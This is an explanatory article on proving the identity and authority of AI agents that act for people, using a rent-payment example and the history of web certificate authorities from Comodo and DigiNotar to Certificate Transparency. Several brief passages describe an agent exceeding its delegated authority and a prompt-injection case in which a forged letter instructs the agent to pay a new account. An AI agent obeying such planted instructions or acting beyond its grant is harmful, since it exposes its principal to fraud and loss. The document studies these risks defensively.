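# Authenticating AI agents that speak or act for a person: lessons from caller ID and web certificates

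## What must be proved when an agent acts for a person

AI agents are AI systems that make telephone calls, send requests and carry out transactions for someone. The person or organisation for whom an agent acts is its principal, and the company or person that runs the software is its operator. The verifier is the bank, clinic or shop that receives the call or request and decides whether to trust it. Telephone networks addressed an older version of this problem with caller ID, which shows the number a call comes from, and the web did so with certificates, which browsers use to check a website's identity. Agents have no settled equivalent yet. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, took up the question in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity*, a survey of the field,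 that the draft names five areas of work but gives no guidance on implementing any of them.

Suppose Maria pays her rent by a regular bank payment of $900 a month, and her landlord writes to say the rent is going up. Maria tells her agent to read the letter and change the payment to the new amount. She sets three limits: the payment can't exceed $1,000 a month, it must go to the same landlord, and the change must be finished by 31 January. The letter gives the new rent as $980. The agent phones the bank's call centre to ask for the change, and the clerk sends the agent to the website, where it fills in the form.

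In *Scoop*, an October report for Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that large US banks had detected third-party agents inside customers' accounts, and that some agents had contacted call centres. Many customers had handed over a username and password, as Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. One bank executive told her that the bank struggles to tell agents apart and to distinguish those a customer has authorized from those that got in without permission. Her unnamed sources also said that Morgan Stanley was blocking third-party agents and that several other banks were restricting them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no "rogue" agents on its platforms.

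### Five questions for the bank

The executive's difficulty is really several difficulties. Before it changes the payment, the bank needs answers to five questions:

1. Which software is this, and who operates it?
2. Who is the principal?
3. Did the principal grant this agent any authority?
4. Does this action fall within the grant?
5. Is the grant still in force?

Proving one of these things does not prove the next. The bank may establish beyond doubt that the caller is an agent run by a well-known operator, but that operator may have a million customers, and a thief could have opened an account there in Maria's name. Even if the agent is Maria's, she may have taken it on to manage her calendar and never mentioned her bank. If she did tell it to change the rent payment, it could misread the letter and ask for $1,980 instead of $980. Or it could ask for the correct $980 the day after she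 fell out with the landlord and withdrew the instruction.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), an early proposal for agent credentials, asks that third parties be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the necessary permissions. The last condition combines the bank's questions 3, 4 and 5, which are better kept apart because each can fail separately. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose, after its sponsor's authority has changed, or on details that differ from those a human approved. They are executives of ChainIT, which sells a product meant to address these failures. But the failures are plausible, and the executives say they are older than AI, since a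 finance director can keep using a delegation after someone has amended it.

Another of their cases shows that even question 4 is harder than it looks. Suppose Maria had let her agent raise her regular payments by up to $100 in total. The agent asks for $80 more by phone and, at the same moment, $80 more on the website. Each system checks the record, finds the allowance unused, and approves the request. Each request is within the limit, but together they total $160. Blackburn and colleagues propose reserving the sum before approving anything, so that only $20 is left when the second request is checked.

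### Identity and authority

South and colleagues define three relevant terms. *Authentication* confirms an entity's identity. *Authorization* determines which actions that identity may perform and which resources it may access, and so sets the limits of what someone has delegated. *Auditability* lets all parties inspect the claims and credentials and verify that they have not been altered. Questions 1 and 2 concern authentication, and the other three concern authorization. Auditability matters a month later, when Maria finds $1,980 gone from her account and tells the bank that she never agreed to it.

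It is not settled who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference. Within days, Wells Fargo was telling customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Under terms like those, a reliable record of what Maria did and did not authorize matters at least as much to her as to the bank.

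A password leaves no such record, because it doesn't separate identity from authority. Whoever types Maria's password can do everything Maria can do, and the website has no way to record that this login came with a $1,000 limit. Businesses are hardly more careful with their own agents. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for programs.

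Better credentials help, but they leave some things unproved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that OAuth, a protocol people commonly use to let one online service use another for them, establishes whether a credential is valid for a given scope, or set of permitted actions. It adds that decentralised identifiers, an identity standard that does not depend on any single company, do not by themselves establish legal authority to act or show that nobody has modified the agent since it received its credentials. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act that the owner can withdraw early. Maria may own her agent for years, for example, but its delegation for the rent errand ends on 31 January.

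The law has long dealt with unclear authority in human agents. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be liable for an agent's act if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission, even if the principal never gave it. This spares outsiders from investigating every agent they deal with. South and colleagues are unsure how the doctrine will apply to AI systems, and would rather give the bank something to check than have it judge by appearances.

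### Signatures, certificates and replay

Strangers on a network usually check a digital signature. The agent holds a pair of matching keys, which are numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone. The agent uses the private key to create a signature from a message. Anyone can use the public key to check that signature, but not to create a new one.

RSA, one of the older signature methods, works even with numbers small enough for a pocket calculator. Suppose the agent's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. The message contains the payment number, 14, the new amount, 980, and the request number, 5.

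1. The agent boils the message down to a short number, the digest. For this toy, add the three numbers (14 + 980 + 5 = 999), divide by 33 and keep the remainder, which is 9.
2. The agent raises the digest to the power of its private key and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 9⁷ is 4,782,969, the remainder is 15. That is the signature, and the agent sends it along with the message.
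3. The bank raises the signature to the power 3, from the public key. 15³ is 3,375, and the remainder after dividing by 33 is 9.
4. The bank works out the digest of the message it received, also gets 9, and accepts the signature.

If somebody along the way changes 980 to 1,980, the digest in step 4 comes out as 19 and the check fails. This toy example provides no real security, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the private key. That is why real RSA keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits. Adding up is also a poor way to make a digest, because payment 15 with amount 979 gives the same total. Real digest functions make it infeasible to find two messages with the same digest.

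The bank now knows only that whoever signed the message holds the private key that matches this public key, and that nobody has changed the message since. To find out whose key it is, the bank needs a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. A certificate authority, or CA, issues the certificate. The bank checks the CA's signature in the same way as the agent's, using the CA's public key, but then it has to find out whose key that is. A second certificate, from another CA, may establish that. The chain of certificates stops at a root, a CA whose public key the bank already holds and has decided to trust. For Maria's agent, the chain might run from the root to a second CA, from there to the operator, and from the operator to the agent.

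Checking the signatures in a certificate chain proves only that each link signed the next. Every check still passes if the certificate authority (CA) certifies an impostor. Preventing that depends on the CA's staff and procedures for making proper inquiries before it signs.

Certificates have an expiry date because keys leak and companies close. If something goes wrong before that date, the issuer can revoke the certificate by publishing a notice that it is no longer valid. The signature is still mathematically correct, so a bank that does not check for the notice, or cannot reach it, will accept the revoked certificate. Grants have the same problem. Maria could write her limits into a message, including the end date of 31 January, sign it with her own key and give it to the agent to show to the bank. A user-signed grant like this is one part of South and colleagues' three-token design. If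 she changes her mind on the 12th, the bank has to learn that from another source, because the signed message still gives 31 January as the end date.

A thief who copies a signed request can replay it, that is, send it again without forging or altering anything. If Maria's rent drops back to $900 in the summer and somebody resends the January message, the signature is still good, and the payment goes up to $980. The request number in the message, 5, is meant to prevent this. The bank keeps a list of the numbers it has seen and refuses a repeat. Engineers call a single-use number a nonce, and usually add the time of sending so that the bank can reject old messages without keeping its list forever. Otsuka and colleagues contrast this with bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so anyone who captures one can replay it. If each request needs a fresh signature over its own details,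 time and nonce, a stolen token is useless without the private key.

### What is different about an agent

A signature identifies a key. For people that has usually been close enough, because a person is in one place and can't be copied, but software can be. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone can copy a model, a program or a key any number of times, and that the copies are cryptographically identical. If two copies of Maria's agent contact the bank with the same key, both pass the signature check. The bank can also learn little from the key about what the agent will do next, since the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions. Otsuka and colleagues describe current methods as authenticating the container (the token or certificate) but not the content (the model, its instructions and the intent behind its next step).

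Ordinary programs are easy to copy too, but they follow steps that a programmer wrote in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, based on the text it reads. Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that this text mixes instructions with outside material, such as the landlord's letter. A forged letter could include an instruction to pay the rent into a new account, and the agent might obey it. This attack is known as prompt injection. Zhou and Zhang answer that information may influence a decision without granting authority, so the letter can supply the figure of $980 but cannot authorize a new payee. They also distinguish a grant from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer that permits a sensitive step or widens the grant. If the letter had put the rent at $1,050, the agent would have needed Maria's approval.

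If Maria only types her limit into the agent's instructions, the bank never sees it, and the limit holds only if the agent follows it. South and colleagues consider plain-language limits too imprecise, and too exposed to injection, to be used alone. "Nothing unreasonable" is open to interpretation, whereas the bank's ordinary software can enforce "payment 14, same payee, at most $1,000" even if the agent misbehaves. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) likewise holds that the specific request must satisfy the policy, and that knowing the agent and its credential is not enough. Structured rules are less flexible, though, because a task like "sort out my finances" can't be reduced to a list of payees. South and colleagues concede that such rules suit accounts and files much better than open-ended tasks.

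Agents may also pass work to other agents. Maria's agent might hand the phone call to a specialist voice agent, so the bank hears from software that Maria has never dealt with. It is accepted that each handover may narrow the authority but never widen it. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service along such a chain trace the authority back to a person. Delegation also makes cancelling harder because, as Zhou and Zhang warn, a delegate can carry on after the agent that engaged it has changed its plan. If Maria calls off the errand, her own agent might stop while the voice agent stays on hold with the bank.

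### Telephone calls and websites as precedents

Caller ID and web certificates are obvious precedents because both have to work between strangers. People answer calls from callers they have never spoken to, and browsers open sites they have never visited, over networks whose owners neither side chose. An agent phoning a clinic for the first time is in the same position. Maria's bank has an easier task because it already knows Maria. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for evidence of the agent, its principal and its authority that the receiving party can verify at the moment of interaction. Caller ID and web certificates have to meet the same condition. But the comparison can mislead. Phone numbers and web addresses are fairly stable labels that somebody assigns and records, while agents multiply and may exist for only seconds. Web certificates mostly prove the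 site's identity to the visitor, whereas an agent is a visitor that must prove itself to the site. Phone companies, rather than callers, sign calls and grade how much they know about the caller. Most importantly, nobody designed either system to convey permission, so a verified number does not show what the caller may ask for. Experience with the two systems is therefore quite useful for answering the bank's first question, somewhat useful for the second, and not much use for the other three.

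## Web certificates and the 2011 attacks on their issuers

Web certificates began with online shopping. In late 1994 Netscape's browser, Navigator, was spreading fast, but web pages travelled as plain text, so anyone who intercepted the traffic could read a card number. According to the security publisher Feisty Duck, an engineer named Kipp Hickman built SSL, a protocol that encrypts the traffic between a browser and a site, within three months. Netscape shipped it in March 1995.

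Encryption alone would not have protected the shopper. An attacker who controls the network can answer in the shop's place, set up an encrypted connection with the shopper and read everything that comes through it. If the attacker also connects to the real shop and passes the traffic along, neither side notices. Engineers call this a man-in-the-middle attack. To prevent it, the browser has to know whose public key it is using.

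Netscape relied on certificate authorities (CAs) to confirm a website's identity. VeriSign, a spin-off from the cryptography company RSA, started selling certificates in 1995, and Navigator showed a closed padlock on a secure connection. According to Verisign, the padlock let a shopper and a merchant with no prior relationship trust each other enough to exchange payment. The merchant chose the CA and paid for the certificate, although the card number at risk was the shopper's.

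### How a CA checked an applicant

According to a Red Hat manual page, *Proving Your Organization's Identity to a CA*, the easiest way for a company to prove its identity to VeriSign was to give its number from Dun & Bradstreet, a firm that keeps records on businesses. A company without a number could send documents and wait for VeriSign to verify them. Network Solutions, another certificate seller, first checked in the public register of domain names whether the applicant had registered the name. It then compared the application with two other records, such as a business licence and a tax number.

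Such checks could fail. VeriSign once issued two certificates for signing software to someone who claimed to be a Microsoft employee. Entrust (2015), a rival CA, calls this incident the first big attack in this field. Issuing a certificate to the wrong party, or in breach of the rules, is called mis-issuance.

### Any issuer could vouch for any site

Each browser maker has a root program, which consists of a list of root CAs that its browser accepts and the rules for getting onto that list. The browser shows a closed padlock if a site's certificate has the right name and dates and its chain ends at any root on the list.

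The browser doesn't check which CA the site actually uses. Even if Google buys all its certificates from one company, the browser will accept a certificate for google.com from any other CA on the list. Marlinspike (2011), in *SSL And The Future Of Authenticity*, complained that VeriSign could sign certificates for sites that weren't its customers.

Root CAs can certify other CAs, so there are far more issuers than roots. In September 2011 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had 54 CAs on its list, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Marlinspike cites a scan in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found about 650 organisations that could sign certificates.

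Suppose each of the 650 issuers independently had a one in a thousand chance of a break-in in a given year. The chance that none would have one is 0.999 to the power 650, or about 52%, which leaves about a 48% chance of at least one. One is enough, because an attacker can pick the worst-run issuer no matter which one a site uses, so a site can't protect itself by paying for a more careful issuer. If Maria's bank accepted agent certificates from 650 issuers, any of them could likewise certify an impostor as her agent.

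People knew about this weakness before 2011. Schneier on Security's *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks Against SSL* describes a small company marketing interception boxes to US government investigators. The boxes needed a forged certificate, which any of more than 100 trusted CAs could issue.

Marlinspike doubted that the number of certificate authorities (CAs) was the real problem. He pointed out that when there was effectively only one, it could charge what it wanted and nobody had any recourse. He worried more that nobody could withdraw trust from a CA later, since a browser that dropped a large one would break a large share of the secure web. Attacks on two CAs that same year tested his point.

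### Comodo, March 2011

Comodo, a large CA, let resellers check applicants on its behalf. On 15 March 2011 an attacker broke into one reseller's account, created a new username and password, and ordered nine certificates. Three were for Yahoo's login page and two for Google sites. The others were for Skype's login page, Microsoft's login page, the Firefox add-ons site and the name "global trustee". Comodo's system issued all nine within two hours.

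An internal check at Comodo caught the nine certificates almost immediately, and the company revoked them. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) said the company knew for certain only that the attacker had received one of them. Someone tested that certificate on a site in Iran, and Comodo's server reported it as revoked. The company concluded that a state was probably behind the attack, but its evidence was circumstantial: mostly Iranian network addresses, and a choice of targets that favoured communications over banking.

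Comodo could have stopped the order with little effort. Smith (2011) argued in *Web Browsers and Comodo Announce A Successful Certificate Authority Attack* that Comodo should have checked for itself who controlled each site. It could also have connected to the sites, seen that they already had certificates from other CAs, and sent the order to a person for review.

Browser makers did not want to rely on revocation alone, because a browser normally checks for it by querying the CA, and an attacker who controls the network can block the query. By default, Firefox continued the connection if it got no answer. Mozilla therefore wrote the serial numbers of the false certificates into Firefox and released the update on 22 March, six days after Comodo's warning. It told users nothing until then, partly because it feared that attackers would block the update. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue*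 (2011) calls this silence "the wrong decision". EFF recounts that outsiders had meanwhile been working out what had happened from the block lists in the browser updates.

Mozilla kept Comodo in its root program, saying that removing trust from Comodo's certificates risked breaking a significant part of the legitimate web. It couldn't cleanly block just the one reseller either, because Comodo had issued the nine certificates directly from a root. Mozilla asked Comodo to use a separate intermediate certificate for each reseller in future, so that browsers could block one reseller without affecting the others.

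### Five weeks inside DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It sold website certificates, issued electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and supplied certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's scheme. After the break-in became public, the security firm Fox-IT investigated. Its chief executive published interim findings in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) on 5 September, after less than a week's work. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report, followed eleven months later and drew on disk images from 265 systems.

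The earliest firm traces of the attack date from 17 June 2011, when an intruder took over two public web servers running outdated software with known security holes. From there the intruder reached the office network and, on 1 July, the part of the network that held the CA servers. That part had no direct internet connection, so the intruder tunnelled in through machines they already controlled.

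DigiNotar protected its servers well physically, with a series of locked doors, a hand scanner and a PIN check. But Prins found that all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak. The servers he examined had no antivirus software, and DigiNotar kept no secure central log.

The separate hardware module that held the CAs' private keys should also have stopped the intruder. It signs certificates without releasing the keys, and only after a staff member has activated them with a smartcard. However, several of DigiNotar's CAs automatically published lists of revoked certificates, and each list needed a signature, so their keys had to be active. The module would therefore sign whatever the compromised servers sent it, and the intruder didn't need to steal a key.

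The intruder first tried to make false certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July, making 283 that day. Two more batches of 124 each followed on 18 and 20 July, for a total of 531. Some carried names belonging to Facebook, Skype, the CIA, Mossad and several rival CAs. Twenty-six were for *.google.com, where the asterisk covers all of Google's subdomains.

The true number may be higher than 531, which counts only the certificates that left a trace. The intruder controlled the servers that held the logs, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering and deleted records. A log with no sign of intrusion was therefore not evidence that none had occurred. The logs also recorded the names on new certificates but not their serial numbers, which a CA needs to revoke them. The investigators recovered 333 of the 531 certificates and knew the other 198 only from log entries.

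Prins had written in September that he had no indication of more rogue certificates, but in the final report the investigators concluded that the true total could not be verified. The later view is the better one, because they had also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Even if 198 of those belong to the log entries, 38 remain unexplained, though software errors may account for some. The intruder could also have made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as DigiNotar's genuine ones, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected CAs, however old it appeared to be.

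### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when a routine test that had stopped working was restored. The test compared issued certificates with the office records and found some that had no record. Staff revoked 128 certificates at once, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July, but they missed the most dangerous one, which the intruder had created for *.google.com on 10 July. Its serial number survived only in a deleted database file that Fox-IT later recovered.

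On 20 July DigiNotar's staff also found a boastful message from the intruder in a script, and on 28 July they learned that someone in Iran had checked the status of a false certificate. Despite these warnings, the company believed by the end of the month that it had contained the break-in. It made no public announcement and did not notify Mozilla, even though some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's add-ons site.

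Large-scale use of the Google certificate started on 4 August, 16 days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in, and continued until 29 August. Nearly all the known harm to users therefore came while DigiNotar knew that an intruder had been issuing certificates but had not told the browser makers.

A warning like Comodo's, with a list of serial numbers to block, would not have stopped the Google certificate, because DigiNotar didn't have that certificate's serial number. But if DigiNotar had also admitted that its records were unreliable, browser makers could have blocked the whole company then, as they did within days of learning about the certificate in August.

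Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* says Mozilla removed DigiNotar permanently because it had failed to notify Mozilla, the extent of the breach was unknown, and attackers were already using the fraudulent certificates. It contrasts DigiNotar with Comodo, which had reported its incident immediately. The comparison is fair, but Comodo was also much harder to remove, so the two cases can't show how a root program would have treated a large certificate authority that didn't report a breach.

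### The browser that refused the certificate

Google's Chrome browser exposed the attack through a check that other browsers lacked. Since version 13, Chrome had included a short list of the issuer keys it would accept for most Google sites, a technique called pinning. ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011) lists the permitted issuers as VeriSign, Google's own authority, Equifax and GeoTrust. DigiNotar was on Chrome's general list of trusted CAs but not on this one.

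On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google help forum. *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* (Palmer, 2011) explained that in such a case Chrome also stops the user from clicking through to the site. On 29 August DigiNotar began to revoke the certificate, but its software had no record of the serial number, so staff had to create a second certificate with the same number and revoke that.

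The discovery owed a good deal to luck, because the attackers had chosen Google's sites and at least one victim used Google's browser. Langley, who worked on pinning at Google, called built-in pins a "crappy, dangerous solution" that was possible only because Google could update Chrome so quickly. Google later offered pinning to other websites but removed it from Chrome in 2017 because sites found it hard to manage (InfoQ, 2023). It kept the pins for its own sites.

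### Counting the victims

Fox-IT counted the victims using DigiNotar's server logs. When a browser opens a secure site, it can send the certificate's serial number to the CA that issued it, which replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The CA logs the time, serial number and IP address of each query. Browsers that received the false Google certificate sent its serial number to DigiNotar, so the investigators could search the logs for that number and count the different IP addresses.

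They found 298,140 addresses between 30 July and 29 August. The first three queries came from an address they had already linked to the intruder, and were presumably a test. DigiNotar's server returned "good" 654,313 times, because it normally did so for any serial number that nobody had revoked. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for any serial number missing from its records. The same log could have alerted DigiNotar in early August if anyone had been checking it for unknown serial numbers.

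The figure of about 300,000 is a rough guide to the number of people, because a family or an office may share one address and one person may use several. Some old browsers, such as Internet Explorer 6, sent no queries.

The two reports also measure the share of victims in Iran differently. Prins put more than 99% of the addresses there. The summary of the final report gives 95%, which the detailed figures show is a share of queries (634,665 out of 665,974). Hoogstraaten and colleagues mention about 6,000 addresses outside Iran, which would put roughly 98% of the addresses inside it. Most of the foreign addresses they sampled belonged to proxies and other relay services, which people in Iran may well have been using. The share of victims in Iran could therefore have been above 99%, even if the share of addresses was slightly lower.

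The remaining differences are small. Prins's timeline lists 19 June as the date DigiNotar detected the incident, but his text and the final report both give 19 July. He also dates the first public mention to 27 August, a day earlier than the final report.

The attackers probably sent users to a fake Google site by planting false entries in the directories that computers use to find websites. There they could collect passwords and login cookies, then use them to read the victims' stored email and reset their Facebook or Twitter passwords through the mailbox.

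### What removal did to Dutch government services

On 29 August, Google announced in *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) that it would disable DigiNotar in Chrome. Mozilla acted just as quickly but, at the Dutch government's request, exempted the PKIoverheid certificates, which the government believed were safe. Fox-IT then found that the intruder had also reached the server that issued those certificates. On 3 September the government withdrew its assurance and took over DigiNotar's operations, and Mozilla dropped the exemption.

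Citizens' logins, vehicle registration and property registration relied on PKIoverheid certificates. The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, told people not to log in to government sites until new certificates were in place, Computerwoche reported. According to IEEE Spectrum, the government in effect sent the country back to pen and paper. *DigiNotar audit* (Frantzen, 2011) notes that ministers proposed leniency for people who missed tax deadlines as a result. A Dutch reader of Frantzen's summary pointed out that the ministers had also asked Microsoft to postpone its own block in the Netherlands. That would have kept services running but left Dutch users open to false certificates for longer. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

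Fox-IT never found proof of a false government certificate, but the services were still disrupted because nobody could tell good certificates from bad ones. Every certificate the intruder made carried a genuine DigiNotar signature, and a valid signature proves only that the issuer's key signed the certificate. A complete list of what DigiNotar had issued would have helped, but nobody could produce one. DigiNotar's records were incomplete, the browser makers had none, and Google learned of a certificate in its own name from a stranger's forum post. Public logs of certificates, which browser makers later came to require, were meant to provide such a list.

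## How the web learned to check its certificate issuers

In 2013, Google engineers published a design for public certificate logs called Certificate Transparency (CT). Certificate authorities (CAs) send the certificates they issue to these logs, and browsers refuse a certificate without evidence of logging. A CA or an intruder in its systems can still issue a false certificate, but it is hard to use one against a modern browser without leaving a public record.

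### How a certificate log works

A log isn't much use if its operator can secretly delete entries. CT logs are therefore append-only, which means the operator can add certificates, but outsiders can tell if it removes or changes one. They can tell because the log uses a Merkle tree, which combines the digests of all the certificates in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until only one number, called the tree head, remains.

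Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D, with the digests 12, 45, 7 and 30. In this simplified example, the log combines two digests by multiplying the first by 3, adding the second and keeping the last two digits.

1. A and B give 3 × 12 + 45 = 81.
2. C and D give 3 × 7 + 30 = 51.
3. Those two results give 3 × 81 + 51 = 294, so the tree head is 94. The operator signs this number and publishes it.

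To prove that C is in the log, the operator needs to supply only 30 and 81. Anyone can combine C's digest, 7, with 30 to get 51, then combine 81 with 51 to get 94. Doubling the size of the log adds one number to the proof, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates contains about 30 numbers.

If the operator swaps B for a certificate with the digest 46, the tree head becomes 97, and anyone who kept the old head will notice. Adding certificates also changes the tree head, but then the operator can show that the old entries are intact. Suppose certificates E and F are added, and their combined digest is 65. Combining the old head, 94, with 65 gives 347, so the new head is 47. Someone who remembers 94 needs only the 65 to check that the new log contains the old entries unchanged. Two-digit digests would be easy to fake, so real logs use 256-bit digests.

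A new certificate goes through the system like this:

1. The CA sends a preliminary version of the certificate to two or more logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. It is only a promise because customers don't want to wait for the next tree head.
3. The CA puts the SCTs into the finished certificate.
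4. A browser that visits the site checks the log operators' signatures on the SCTs and shows an error if there are too few. Chrome has required SCTs in new certificates since April 2018. Safari followed later that year, and Firefox in 2025.
5. Monitors, which are programs that read every new log entry, alert a site's owner when a certificate appears in the site's name.

In 2016 Facebook's monitor found duplicate certificates for some of the company's own domains, and Facebook had them revoked immediately, according to The Hacker News' *Certificate Authority*. If the logging system had been in place in July 2011, browsers would have refused the DigiNotar intruder's false *.google.com certificate unless it was logged. If the intruder had logged it, Google could have found it within about a day instead of seven weeks later.

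CT doesn't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate. Log operators accept any certificate from a recognised CA without checking whether the applicant was entitled to it, so a false one looks like any other entry until the domain's owner notices it. The owner must then get the CA to revoke it, and an attacker can use it in the meantime. Browsers also rarely check that log operators publish the certificates they sign SCTs for. A dishonest operator could leave one out, which is why Chrome requires SCTs from at least two different operators.

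### How browser makers came to discipline CAs

Marlinspike had worried in 2011 that no browser could realistically drop a large CA. Symantec's case would show whether he was right. The company had bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010, and by Google's count its certificates made up more than 30% of valid certificates in early 2015. That September, a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested appeared in CT logs. Symantec said it had issued the certificate as a test. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, a researcher searching the logs, found more certificates that the domain owners had not authorized, and Google began investigating the outside companies that checked applicants for Symantec.

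In March 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. The Hacker News reported Google's figure of 30,000 improperly issued certificates, but Symantec admitted to only 127. Google's figure includes every certificate issued by partners that Symantec had not properly supervised, so it doesn't mean that 30,000 certificates went to impostors.

Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another large CA, which replaced customers' certificates for free. Site owners had about a year to prepare, compared with days for the Dutch government, but they still had to find and replace every affected certificate. Visitors to sites that missed the deadline got a full-page warning.

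Entrust's removal in 2024 began with a smaller fault, the issuing of more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required link to the company's policy document. Entrust at first refused to revoke them. In June Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing several years of compliance failures and unkept promises. Mozilla followed, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in 2025.

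Google gave similar reasons in May 2025 for removing Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telephone company, and Netlock, a Hungarian CA. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), neither had made measurable progress after its public incident reports. Google did not accuse them of certifying an attacker. Ryan Hurst, who founded Google's CA, attributes most removals to CAs that misdiagnose their failures, repeat them and don't deliver promised improvements, in *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* on his blog, Unmitigated Risk.

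Chrome's method in these later cases spares site owners most of the disruption. For Chunghwa and Netlock, it kept accepting certificates whose earliest SCT was dated 31 July 2025 or earlier, and refused newer ones. A site could keep its certificate until it expired and then had to get the next one from another CA. The date in an SCT comes from the log operator, so a CA can't get round the cut-off by backdating certificates. WoSign, a Chinese CA that browser makers began to remove in 2016, had backdated certificates to escape an earlier rule.

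Browser makers have this power because a certificate is nearly useless if the main browsers reject it. They choose the default list of trusted CAs, and few users ever change it. Mozilla's early policy already reserved the choice of CAs to Mozilla, based on the benefits and risks to typical users, yet Mozilla kept Comodo in 2011. Since then, CT has given browser makers evidence that the CA doesn't control, and switching to another CA has become much easier for site owners. Through Chrome's root program, Google now also decides what public certificates are for, and is ending their use to identify a site's visitors. Its test for keeping a CA is whether the CA's value to users exceeds its risk. That test leaves a lot to the judgment of Google, which competes with the CAs.

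Browser makers also still depend on CAs for information. In April 2025 SECOM, a Japanese CA, used a Chrome-trusted root to certify another root that Chrome did not trust. Two CAs run by a different company sat below the second root, so Chrome began to trust them as well, without the approval that its rules require. SECOM had asked Google about the plan beforehand but hadn't mentioned the two CAs. Google noticed 16 months later, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *SECOM*, and by then the two CAs had issued nearly 54,000 certificates. SECOM has found no false certificates among them.

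### False certificates that nobody acted on

Root programs don't all trust the same CAs. In September 2025 it emerged that Fina, a small Croatian CA, had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that the network company Cloudflare runs to look up websites' addresses over encrypted connections. An attacker who could divert a user's traffic could have used one of these certificates to impersonate the service and send the user to fake sites. Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did, which exposed people who used Edge or other software that relied on Windows' list of trusted CAs.

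Unmitigated Risk (2025) puts Fina's total at about 201 unexpired certificates, far too few to justify the risk of trusting it. The false ones were in the public logs, and two from May were still valid in September. Cloudflare hadn't acted, even though it runs a monitoring service itself. It later counted twelve false certificates going back to February 2024 and accepted that it should have caught them. Fina described them as tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. CT worked as designed, since the evidence was public throughout. Public logs of agents' certificates would likewise protect only those operators that watch them and have someone ready to respond.

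### Why revocation failed

Finding a false certificate helps only if browsers then stop accepting it. CAs have offered browsers two ways to check whether a certificate has been revoked. A browser can download the CA's full list of revoked certificates, but these lists grew too long to fetch while a user waits for a page. Or it can query the CA about a single certificate, as the Iranian victims' browsers did with DigiNotar, but this slows the page down and lets the CA see which sites people visit.

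The revocation query also fails whenever the CA's server is down. Browser makers didn't want one CA's outage to block thousands of sites, so most browsers loaded the site anyway when they got no answer, as Firefox did at the time of the Comodo attack. An attacker who could block the query could therefore get past the check. Langley at Google compared the check in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps when you crash. Chrome stopped making routine queries that year and relied instead on a short list of important revocations that Google sends to browsers. Firefox later found a way to compress the full list of revocations. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, switched off its query service in 2025.

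CAs have trouble with revocation as well, because a site whose certificate they revoke may stop working. Industry rules give them 24 hours or five days to revoke a faulty certificate, depending on the fault. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found that a software bug had affected three million certificates. It revoked about 1.7 million by its deadline and left more than a million in use rather than break the sites. In July 2024 DigiCert announced that it would revoke over 83,000 certificates within 24 hours, because it had left an underscore out of a check on who controlled each domain. One customer, the payments company Alegeus, got a court order to stop it. Rowley, a DigiCert executive, reported on Mozilla's public tracker that the company delayed the revocation after talking to root programs.

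Microsoft's case in 2025 was far larger. According to Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services*, a policy document contained a copying error about a technical setting in the company's certificates. The certificates themselves were fine, but because they no longer matched the published policy, the rules required Microsoft to revoke them within five days. Microsoft had issued about 100 million certificates under the faulty document, and 75 million were still valid.

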